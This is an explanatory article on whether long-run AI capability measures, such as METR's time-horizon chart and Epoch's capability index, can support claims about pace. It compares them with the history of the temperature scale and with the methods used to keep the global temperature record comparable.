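# Long-run measures of AI capability compared with the global temperature record

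## The comparison and the argument built on it

The instrumental temperature record is a series of global surface temperatures going back to about 1850, which climate scientists build from thermometer readings on land and at sea. The usual graph plots each year's anomaly, which is how far temperatures were, in degrees Celsius, above or below the average for the same places and seasons over a reference period, often 1951–1980. The line varies from year to year but rises overall. The decade 2011–2020 was about 1.09 °C warmer than 1850–1900.

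Graphs of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) go back only to about 2019. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The graph plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) set out the method with a suite of 170 tasks, and the original series in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with models from 2019. Another graph, from the research organisation Epoch AI, plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that researchers infer from results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare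 AI models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126 on this index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Both graphs are meant to track AI capability, meaning how well an AI system can do tasks. That is a loose notion, and each measure captures only part of it. Most of the interest is in frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, and how fast they improve. AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point, since it hardly matters whether a model's "true" horizon is 12 hours or 16 if the trend holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*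 fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability, checked how well each curve predicted held-out data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four.

The AI claims are about pace, like a climate scientist's claim that warming has sped up. Others can check the climate claim against the temperature record, but it is much less clear whether anyone can check the AI claims in the same way.

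### Who draws the comparison

Gregory Lewis drew the comparison most sharply in an essay of August 2026. He wants a vertical axis on which one more unit of AI capability always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount hotter, and he concludes that no current measure provides one. A year earlier, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) made a similar contrast. Length and temperature are single physical quantities with well-established rules for measurement, whereas AI research deals with capability, robustness, fairness, interpretability and other attributes that overlap or lack a clear definition. AI systems also change with further training, and their performance can vary dramatically from one context to the next, a complication that physicists seldom face when measuring something simple.

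In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the history of temperature as a precedent for how a field comes to have a standard, rather than as a standard that AI fails to meet. They cite Hasok Chang's 2004 history to show that temperature was itself an invented construct, with reference points people already knew, such as freezing and boiling water. They see no obstacle in principle to doing the same for cognitive capabilities.

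### The argument in four premises

The sceptical use of the comparison amounts to this:

1. Scientists read warming from one physically defined quantity, which people have measured since the 1850s.
2. Each AI benchmark stops telling the best models apart within a few years.
3. No index or trend line that researchers build from such tests keeps a fixed meaning for long.
4. Only a measure that keeps its meaning allows anyone to check a claim about pace, or a forecast.

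Therefore nobody can check claims about the long-run pace of AI as they can check claims about warming.

The claim about benchmarks has the clearest evidence. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top. Its data on mathematics include an example. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems, and telling frontier models apart again required a harder test, FrontierMath, on which GPT-5 scored 27%.

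Saturation alone proves little, because thermometers also have limited ranges, and a laboratory that needs a wider range switches thermometers. The argument depends mostly on the further claim that joining tests together, or drawing a trend line through them, does not produce a scale with a constant meaning. Romero and colleagues give two reasons to believe this. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on a test, loses most of its use once a harder test replaces the saturated one, because those people never took the new test. And when statisticians derive a scale from a population of AI models, that population is the reference point, and it changes quickly as new models arrive.

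The words "for long" also need a number. A claim about warming since the nineteenth century requires a measure that keeps the same meaning for about 170 years. Fox thinks the METR chart suggests that AI progress moved onto a faster trend in 2024, and testing that claim requires a measure that keeps its meaning for perhaps six or seven years. An index could settle that question even if its meaning drifted badly over half a century. The premise therefore has to be that AI indices drift within the few years that people make claims about, and only evidence about particular indices can establish that.

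The premise about temperature simplifies how the record is made. The global figure combines the temperature of sea water with that of air over land, and several research groups publish their own versions. The climate record would fail a standard that required a single reading from a single instrument, so the contrast with AI capability measures has to rest on whatever keeps the meaning of the temperature figure the same while instruments and methods change.

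The remaining premise is about checking. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that people who plot benchmark scores over time to look for speed-ups or extend the trend learn nothing real unless the scores have natural units, and that most scores have none. Perrier makes the milder claim that valid measurement may help researchers spot new capabilities early and forecast what comes next. How much a bad scale matters depends on the kind of scale and on what someone wants to conclude from it.

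### Observables and latent variables

An observable is a quantity that a stated procedure can measure repeatedly with the same meaning each time. Perrier counts energy use, voltage and a model's numerical weights among the things that researchers can measure directly. No instrument measures capability directly. Researchers who want a single number for it usually treat it as a latent variable, which they infer from many scores using a statistical model. In *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Koyejo recalls that psychologists did this early on with traits that seemed impossible to measure, and argues that AI needs a similar approach.

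A measure can be valid even if it is indirect. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists temperature among the "derived" magnitudes, which an observer determines through another quantity, such as the volume of a column of mercury. Perrier distinguishes what an instrument indicates from the outcome of the measurement. The height of the mercury and a benchmark score of 92% are indications, while temperature and capability are the outcomes people want. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a theory. Physics provides one for mercury, but for benchmark scores researchers rely on a statistical model with its own assumptions.

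### Three kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it is possible to measure human sensation. The committee debated for seven years without reaching agreement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) attributes the disagreement to the meaning of the word "measurement" and proposes classifying scales by what one can do to their numbers without losing information. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as labels, like those on football players, it describes three kinds of scale.

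An ordinal scale gives only order. Race placings, for example, show who finished ahead of whom, but the gap between first and second could be a hundredth of a second and the gap between second and third ten minutes. Relabelling the scale loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has order and equal steps. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But the zero is a convention, so ratios of readings carry no information. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Readings on an interval scale can be converted to another scale by any formula $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive.

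A ratio scale also has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, zero is the lowest possible temperature, so 300 kelvins is twice 150 kelvins. The object at 60 °C is at 333 kelvins and the one at 30 °C is at 303, so the first is about a tenth hotter. The only transformation a ratio scale allows is multiplication by a constant, $x' = ax$.

Claims about pace depend on these distinctions directly. Suppose a measure gives the scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ at three equally spaced dates. Progress sped up if

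$$s_3 - s_2 > s_2 - s_1.$$

On an interval scale, a change of units replaces each score $x$ with $ax + b$, where $a$ is positive. When two changes in score are compared, $b$ cancels and both changes are multiplied by $a$, so the larger one stays larger. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores has meaning, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed, and the result of the comparison can change. For example, the scores 1, 2 and 3 look like steady progress, but cubing them gives 1, 8 and 27, an acceleration, and taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, a slowdown. A claim that something doubles every so many months requires a ratio scale, because adding $b$ to every score changes the ratios. Claims about the pace of warming require only an interval scale, and they can be based on anomalies because subtracting a reference average only moves the zero.

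AI measures fall into all three kinds. Perrier classes leaderboard rankings as ordinal, a hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers as interval, and training time and energy use as ratio. A time horizon is measured in minutes, which also have a true zero, so it can double, but capability need not double with it. If one model is better than another at programming but worse at law, even ranking them by overall capability requires deciding how much each subject counts, and Perrier allows that a single scale for capability might not exist.

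Stevens was less strict in practice than his classification suggests. He described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he noted that psychologists often get fruitful results from averaging ordinal scores, even though this strictly breaks the rules. The size of the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. An AI trend line on an imperfect scale may therefore be roughly right, but nobody can say how far off it is without some outside check on the steps.

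### Six requirements for a lasting measure

The theory of scales covers only part of what a long record needs, because the record also has to hold up when instruments change and when people have a stake in its results. Together, the theory of scales and the practice of climate monitoring suggest six requirements.

1. *A fixed definition.* If the quantity means one thing in 2019 and another in 2026, a difference between the two dates may come from the change of definition.
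2. *Equal steps.* Unless one more unit stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale, nobody can tell steady progress from acceleration.
3. *Enough range.* A measure at its floor or ceiling shows no change even when there is plenty.
4. *Continuity when instruments change.* Without a period of overlap, a jump between the old instrument and the new one looks like a jump in the thing itself.
5. *Independence from the thing measured and from its makers.* A ruler that stretches along with the object is useless, and makers have reasons to prefer some results to others.
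6. *Replication by others.* Separate groups catch errors that one group will miss in its own work.

Climate science has written rules for keeping its records continuous. They come from the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that sets standards for climate observation. Under the rules in GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables*, operators should keep long-running stations going for as long as possible and run old and new instruments side by side for long enough to determine the bias between them. According to GCOS, the parties to the UN climate convention adopted ten basic principles, in paraphrased form, in November 1999. The World Meteorological Organization adopted the complete set in 2003. AI evaluation had no equivalent when Perrier surveyed it in 2025 and found a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can properly compare.

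Independent measurement is harder for AI than for climate because AI companies have a stake in the record of their own progress and some influence over it. Epoch AI builds its index from its own test runs and scores that model developers report. METR takes no money from the major AI companies but does receive free computing credits from them, and The Star describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. None of this shows that any particular number is wrong.

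The temperature record is well replicated. NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Berkeley Earth, and Britain's Hadley Centre with the University of East Anglia each produce a global series, using largely independent methods, and their results agree closely. METR's tracker depends on one organisation of about 30 people, which warns that its limited capacity may lead it to publish a model's time horizon late or skip the model.

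## How temperature came to have a scale

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each used their own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". This made it hard to compare readings from different makers' thermometers. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists went on to develop a scale with equal steps and a true zero, which they achieved only in the 1850s. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of its tables.

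### Fixed points and the trouble with boiling water

Thermometer makers first needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that anyone could mark a scale by them. More than twenty proposals survive. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood, Joachim Dalencé used freezing water and melting butter, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1771 still listed freezing water and congealing wax.

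To check that a fixed point is fixed, one seems to need a thermometer, and to make a thermometer one needs fixed points. People could start with touch, which distinguishes hot from cold in clear cases. A thermoscope, an unnumbered tube of fluid that expands with heat, matches touch in those cases, and people can then use it to correct touch in others. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bath, the bath feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope shows a single level. A thermoscope can also show whether its fluid rises to the same level every time water boils. Once makers have confirmed fixed points this way, they can add numbers. Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for this process, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may correct it.

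Boiling water turned out to be a poor fixed point. Its temperature varies with air pressure, so a Royal Society committee, formed in 1776, recommended a standard pressure. But Jean-André De Luc had already found that water can boil at different temperatures even at the same pressure. He suspected that dissolved air makes water bubble at too low a temperature, and he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. At normal pressure the purged water boiled at 112.2 °C, and in 1869 Georg Krebs got water to 200 °C.

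Steam gave a steadier fixed point than boiling water. Henry Cavendish proposed hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of dipping it in the water, and in 1842 François Marcet confirmed that water boiling at over 105 °C gives off steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that steam without dust in it can cool below its usual condensing temperature and stay steam. The steam point had therefore seemed steady partly by luck, because experimenters used ordinary air, which is dusty, without filtering it. A fixed point is defined partly by a procedure, which other people must be able to repeat with the same result.

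### Three liquids, three scales

Two fixed points settle only the ends of a scale. Suppose a maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one at 0 and 100, and divides the space between into 100 equal parts. As the three warm up together, they give these readings, which NYU's notes take from Chang:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
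| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The readings on all three thermometers rise from each row to the next, so they give the same order, but the steps differ in size. Mercury climbs in four steps of 25, while alcohol climbs by 22, 22, 26 and 30, and water by 5, 21, 31 and 43. If someone heated a bath so that the mercury rose at a steady rate, a person watching only the water thermometer would conclude that the heating was speeding up.

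Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the problem of nomic measurement. An observer infers the temperature $X$ from the liquid's height $Y$ using a law $X = f(Y)$. Finding $f$ by experiment requires values of both $X$ and $Y$, but the thermometer was supposed to supply the values of $X$.

De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water. A mixture of equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should be halfway between them in temperature, so a correct thermometer should read halfway. On his scale of 80 degrees, halfway was 40, where mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and John Dalton pointed out that mixing proved little until someone established whether that was true. Dalton's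 theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

### Regnault's test and Kelvin's definition

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that needed almost no theory. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer measures temperature accurately, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. He called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings varied with the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one in ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers passed, and two that Regnault filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

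Regnault's comparability test could rule out an instrument, but passing it did not show that the instrument's steps were equal. Water thermometers would all show that false acceleration even if they agreed perfectly with each other. The test also could not have shown which type was right if two had passed it and disagreed with each other.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he accepted the air thermometer for practical work but called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He based his own scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or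 air. Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat falling one degree produces the same work anywhere on the scale. By this standard the degrees of the air thermometer were unequal, and 200 on the air scale corresponded to about 180 on his.

James Joule then persuaded him that an engine converts some of its heat into work and does not merely pass it down. In 1854 Thomson adopted a second definition, in which the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies stand in the same ratio as the heat a perfect engine takes in from one and gives out to the other:

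$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hot body's temperature is four thirds that of the cold one. Physicists still use this ratio scale.

Thomson's two temperature scales are both independent of any substance and always put temperatures in the same order, but they space them differently. On the first scale, $\theta$, from 1848, a unit of heat passing through a small drop $d\theta$ gives work proportional to $d\theta$. On the second, $T$, the same work is proportional to $dT/T$. So $\theta = a \log T + b$, and the rise from 200 to 400 kelvins is as big on the 1848 scale as the rise from 400 to 800. According to NYU's notes, Thomson found the second definition convenient partly because it agreed closely with the air thermometer. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, argues that thermodynamics gave only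 weak reasons to think there are facts about how much hotter one thing is than another, and that the strong reasons came later, from statistical mechanics.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition still had to be connected to a real thermometer. Joule and Thomson pushed real gases through a narrow opening and used the slight change in temperature to work out how far those gases depart from an ideal one. The resulting corrections to the air thermometer were under half a degree up to 300 °C. Calculating them was circular, because it meant using air-thermometer readings in place of true temperatures. It works as an approximation because the two are close, and one can repeat the calculation with the corrected readings.

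### Two links from a score to capability

Reading a thermometer requires one inference, from the height of the liquid to the temperature, but interpreting an AI score requires two, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability*. The first is from the score to the skill tested, such as answering mathematics questions, and the second is from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. For example, a stopwatch measures a footballer's speed on a true ratio scale, so the first inference is nearly perfect, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Sometimes both inferences hold. Someone who takes twice as long as a professional to run 100 metres is about half as fast, with a few quibbles.

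Claims about order can hold even when the links are loose. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. Claims about size need both links to be close to laws, because a nonlinear link changes the relative sizes of the differences. Otherwise, as Lewis concludes, the score is only an ordinal measure of capability and cannot support claims about pace. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a version of the same problem in psychometrics. Some psychometricians point out that if a statistical model of ability fits the test data, any order-preserving transformation of its scores gives an equally valid model.

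The argument holds for scores that give only order, but few measures are that limited. The largest step on the alcohol thermometer is about 1.4 times the smallest, so if the true rate of warming doubled, alcohol would still show an acceleration. On the water thermometer the largest step is more than eight times the smallest, so a measured doubling of the rate could easily be an artefact. Lewis allows that people can roughly rank some gaps as well as positions. Most people would agree, for instance, that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

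### Whether AI could follow the same path

Physicists started without a correct thermometer and improved bad ones by comparing them, which is encouraging for AI measurement. When instruments that work in different ways agree over a wide range, they most likely respond to one common cause, although two separate properties that usually rise together would produce the same agreement. AI researchers could run something like Regnault's test today by splitting a collection of benchmarks in two at random, building an index from each half, and checking whether the two indices agree on the size of the gaps between models. AI systems are also easier to test repeatedly than people are, since they do not tire and testers can reset them.

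A temperature scale made by joining different instruments can be badly wrong. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heats by how much pieces of clay shrank. To connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, he used the expansion of silver, whose range overlapped with mercury's at the low end and clay's at the high end. The combined scale put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, but the modern value is about 1,763 °F. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged that the rival methods, such as melting ice or heating platinum, were individually no better founded than Wedgwood's clay. They prevailed because their results roughly agreed with one another.

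Under Perrier's programme for a formal measurement theory, researchers would first ask whether a scale exists at all. They would take a relation such as "at least as capable as" on a stated set of tasks and check whether it is consistent. For example, if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A should be at least as capable as C. When such a relation meets certain axioms, a theorem guarantees that numbers can represent it, and stronger axioms give the scale equal steps. Perrier also points to additive conjoint measurement, which can derive interval scales for several attributes at once from their joint effects. For AI, the attributes might be a model's ability and a task's difficulty, and the joint effect its success rate. This would answer the problem of order, at least for the first link. Lewis objects that the resulting scale would be a good measure of answering benchmark questions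 but would leave the second link as loose as before. Perrier's paper is an outline and offers no finished scale of capability.

Two other proposals are more concrete. Romero and colleagues want to take fixed points from the world's population. If a share $p$ of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is $L = -\log_B p$. With $B = 10$, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, and at level 2 if one in a hundred can. These reference points would not shift whenever a new model came out. But nobody has tested the whole world, so a language model has to extrapolate from the people who were tested. The scale is also limited by the number of people. With about eight billion alive, the hardest question that any of them can answer is just below level 10.

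Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, comes closer to Kelvin, because theory defines the unit. The test asks AI models to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The difficulty of an item, in bits, is

$$Kt = \min_p \left\{ c(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \right\}.$$

Here $p$ is a prompt that makes a fixed reference model produce the right continuation, $c(p)$ is the prompt's length in bits, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes on the way. A prompt is longer in bits when the reference model finds it less probable given the sequence so far. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the answer. Among twelve language models, success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and ability on the test correlated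 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (0.76).

The scale is an advance because it does not depend on how humans or the tested models perform. But its values do depend on the reference model, which makes it more like Regnault's air thermometer than Kelvin's definition. There is also a choice like the one between Thomson's two scales, since counting the search effort itself instead of its logarithm would turn a steady trend in bits into an exponential one. And the scale measures the ability to continue sequences, which is only part of what people mean by capability.

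Lewis thinks that AI may be where thermometry was in its early days, but he doubts that AI researchers will be as lucky. AI has few outside fixed points, and people tend to design benchmarks around what current models can almost do. People also agree much less about which systems are capable than about what is hot. And most thermometric fluids expand nearly in proportion to one another, whereas AI measures differ in functional form. The Epoch index rises roughly linearly, while time horizons rise exponentially. That last reason is weaker than it looks, since Thomson's two scales differed by a logarithm and both were legitimate. Physicists could choose between them because they had a theory of heat that connected temperature to work. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability, and *Position* (2025) warns that scores based on different theories of capability measure different things,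 so nobody can compare them directly.

Temperature may also be the wrong precedent for AI capability. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a 2018 conference abstract, applies Chang's account to measures of quality of life and finds that people can standardise the meaning of "temperature" but not of "quality of life". If "capability" is like "quality of life" in this respect, better instruments will not converge on a single number, because there is no single thing for them to measure.

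Lewis considers dropping the idea of one underlying quantity. People would then argue about specific questions, such as whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, and look at incidents, insurance premiums and the results of cyber tests. For AI in general, he considers economic indicators the least bad summary. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking milestones and comparing sample outputs from old and new models side by side. Lewis does not drop the single quantity entirely, because some measures are plainly worse than others even when nobody can define exactly what they measure. A happy childhood is hard to define, but it is certainly not proportional to the money spent on birthday presents. Without a single quantity, researchers could still find that AI had sped up at detecting software flaws or proving theorems, but nobody could check the general claim that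 "AI progress has sped up".

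## How the temperature record and the Keeling curve are kept comparable

Researchers calculate the global temperature from a very large number of thermometer readings, each of which measures only the air or water around the instrument. People took many of these readings to forecast the weather or run a ship. The premise that scientists read warming from one physically defined quantity therefore fits the individual readings much better than it fits the global figure.

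The Met Office Hadley Centre and the University of East Anglia produce the HadCRUT temperature series. *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850* (Morice, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step how the fifth version, HadCRUT5, was made. Other groups follow much the same outline but make different choices at several steps.

### Why the graph shows anomalies

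Weather stations on land measure the air temperature inside a shielded enclosure. HadCRUT5 can use monthly averages from 7,983 stations. After checking for errors, the researchers subtract from each monthly average the station's own mean for that month over 1961–1990. What remains is the anomaly:

$$a_i(t) = T_i(t) - \bar{T}_i,$$

where $T_i(t)$ is the temperature at station $i$ in a given month and $\bar{T}_i$ is that station's mean for the same calendar month.

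Suppose a network has two stations, one that averages 5 °C and one that averages 25 °C, so the mean reading is 15 °C. If the cold station closes, the mean reading rises to 25 °C even though the weather hasn't changed. Now suppose each station was 0.4 °C above its own average that year. The mean of these differences, which are called anomalies, is 0.4 °C with both stations or with only one.

Subtracting each station's average removes differences in how warm places are, but not in how fast they are warming, so closing a station can still change the mean anomaly. If the cold station had been 1.2 °C above its average and the warm one 0.4 °C, closing the cold station would have cut the mean anomaly from 0.8 to 0.4 °C. This matters in practice because the Arctic is warming faster than the rest of the planet and has few thermometers.

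Anomalies also vary less from place to place than temperatures do. A valley and the ridge above it may differ by several degrees, but when one has an unusually warm month, the other usually does too. A station's anomaly is therefore a fair estimate for nearby places that have no station.

### Finding false steps on land

Anomalies help only if each station keeps measuring the same thing. But over a century, a station may move, change its thermometer or shelter, or end up inside a town. Climate scientists remove the resulting jumps in a process called homogenisation.

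Suppose a station moves uphill after its second year, to a site where it reads 0.8 °C lower. Its anomalies, which are still relative to the old site's average, might look like this in °C:

| Year | Station | Mean of unmoved neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The station's readings fell by 0.7 °C between the first two years and the last two, while its neighbours' readings rose by 0.1 °C. Subtracting the neighbours' readings from the station's removes the weather they shared. The remaining difference averages 0 before the move and −0.8 °C after it. Adding 0.8 °C to the station's later readings changes them to 0.3 and 0.5 °C, so the station shows the same slight warming as its neighbours.

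The groups correct station records in different ways. HadCRUT5 mostly uses station series that national weather services or research projects have already corrected. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) applies an automated algorithm to its station records, and Berkeley Earth estimates the corrections and the temperature map together. According to Morice and colleagues, the choice of method can produce regional differences, especially where stations are far apart.

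Comparing a weather station with its neighbours cannot reveal a false change in temperature that they all share. If a weather service replaced every shelter in a country in the same year, the differences between its stations would stay the same and the false step would remain in the record. The slow growth of cities can have the same effect. HadCRUT5 therefore treats leftover errors from urban growth and non-standard shelters as shared across a region, which widens the uncertainty range more than independent errors would.

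### Buckets, engine rooms and buoys

Water covers about 70% of the planet, so most of the global figure comes from the sea. Sailors used to haul up a bucket of seawater and put a thermometer in it. Water in a canvas bucket loses heat, largely by evaporation, so those readings tended to be too low. Later, many ships measured the water they drew in to cool their engines, and heat from the engine room tended to make those readings too high. Drifting buoys now take automatic readings at a depth of about 20 cm.

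The Hadley Centre converts all of these sea temperature readings to what a drifting buoy would have measured. It adjusts early bucket readings using a physical model of how fast a bucket loses heat. It compares ships' readings from the 1940s on with oceanographers' near-surface measurements, and those from the early 1990s on with buoy measurements.

Finding out which method each ship used is harder, because the records are often missing or wrong. One group that Morice and colleagues cite inferred the method from how readings rose and fell over the day, and found that engine-room measurements had been more common than researchers assumed. The global average is uncertain before the 1870s because there were too few readings. It is about as uncertain in the 1940s, because nobody knows well enough how crews took their readings during the Second World War.

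A changing measurement error distorts a trend more than a constant one. Engine-room readings of sea temperatures were too warm in the 1960s, and the error shrank during the 1970s and again from the early 2000s. If ships read 0.3 °C too high in one decade and 0.1 °C too high in a later one, while the sea warms by 0.3 °C, the raw readings rise by only 0.1 °C. Gradually replacing ships with buoys creates a similar problem, which comes up in disputes about the recent pace of warming.

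Sea-surface adjustments reduce the warming measured over the whole record, although people who distrust adjusted data often suspect that the adjustments create it. The differences between competing adjustment schemes are smaller than the adjustments themselves.

### From scattered anomalies to one number

Researchers divide the globe into boxes and average the anomalies within each box before calculating the global average, so that regions with many thermometers don't dominate. In HadCRUT5, each box measures 5° of latitude by 5° of longitude. Boxes shrink towards the poles, and one at 60° north has about half the area of one at the equator, so the global average weights each box by its area.

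On a coast, a box combines both kinds of measurement:

$$T = f\,T_{\text{land}} + (1-f)\,T_{\text{sea}},$$

where $f$ is the share of the box that is land. HadCRUT5 gives land at least 25% of the weight in boxes that contain a weather station, since a small island would otherwise count for almost nothing.

The same weighting explains the headline figures. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) is part of a yearly update to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), using the IPCC's methods. It reports that land warmed by 1.81 °C between 1850–1900 and 2016–2025, and the ocean by 1.03 °C. With 30% land and 70% ocean, the average is 0.3 × 1.81 + 0.7 × 1.03, or about 1.26 °C, which is also the paper's global figure.

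HadCRUT4, the previous version, left out boxes without data, which amounts to assuming that they warmed at the average rate of the others. HadCRUT5 comes in two versions, one that keeps the gaps and one that fills most of them using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that treats anomalies at two places as more strongly correlated the closer the places are. It estimates each box as a weighted average of the available data, giving more weight to near and reliable readings. The researchers used data from 1961–1990, when coverage was nearly global, to estimate how quickly the correlation weakens with distance. They leave a box blank where nearby data constrain the estimate too weakly.

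The air above sea ice can be far colder than the water beneath it, so HadCRUT5 treats ice-covered sea as land and estimates its anomaly from air temperatures at the nearest stations. With the gaps filled, its maps first cover 90% of the globe in the 1900s and exceed 97% in the 1960s, after permanent monitoring of Antarctica had begun.

### What the uncertainty range includes

For the version with gaps, Morice and colleagues write the estimated global anomaly as the true one plus four errors:

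$$\hat{T}(t) = T(t) + \varepsilon_b(t) + \varepsilon_p(t) + \varepsilon_u(t) + \varepsilon_c(t).$$

The term $\varepsilon_b$ is the error that many readings share, for example because the correction for canvas buckets is slightly off. The term $\varepsilon_p$ covers errors particular to one ship or buoy, which carries them from one grid box to another. The term $\varepsilon_u$ covers independent errors, such as a misread thermometer, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the error from having no data for parts of the globe.

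Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If 1,000 readings each have an independent error of about 0.5 °C, the error of their average is about $0.5/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.016 °C. If all 1,000 share an error of 0.5 °C, the average is wrong by 0.5 °C, and more readings of the same kind won't help. This is why a record made with crude thermometers can be precise to within a tenth of a degree or so, and why researchers work so hard to correct the shared errors in sea temperatures measured from buckets of water.

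To see how much the shared errors matter, the researchers compute the temperature record 200 times, varying the uncertain corrections within plausible limits. Each version covers the whole period since 1850, and the spread among the versions contributes to the published uncertainty range. Readers can check whether a trend holds under different corrections by calculating it in all 200 versions.

### How far revisions move the record

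The move from HadCRUT4 to HadCRUT5 was a large revision for this field. Better ocean data raised the estimate of warming in recent years by around 0.1 °C, according to Skeptical Science, and filling gaps in coverage, especially in the Arctic, added up to another 0.1 °C. In the twenty-first century, the new global series lies above the upper 95% limit of the old one.

The old range was therefore too narrow. It covered only the errors that its makers knew how to quantify, and their understanding of the measurements taken in ships' engine rooms later changed. The current range could also prove too narrow, and Morice and colleagues warn that their error estimates for the ocean data are incomplete. But the revision did bring HadCRUT closer to the other groups' series, as one would expect if it corrected a real mistake.

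*Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (Sippel, Kent and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the global temperature twice, once from land data alone and once from ocean data alone. The two reconstructions agree in most years, but between 1900 and 1930 the ocean version averages 0.26 °C colder, as Scimex's *Early 20th century oceans might have been warmer than we thought* reports. The gap is larger than climate models show, and natural records such as tree rings and corals do not support such cold oceans. Sippel and colleagues suspect an uncorrected error from bucket sampling.

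ECO Magazine's *Research Shows Oceans Were Less Cold Than Thought* reports that correcting the cold bias in early twentieth-century ocean temperatures would leave the total warming since 1850–1900 unchanged but make that period's warming more gradual. An error in the middle of a record can distort the rate of warming without changing the total. If temperatures there are too low, the line looks too flat before that point and too steep after it.

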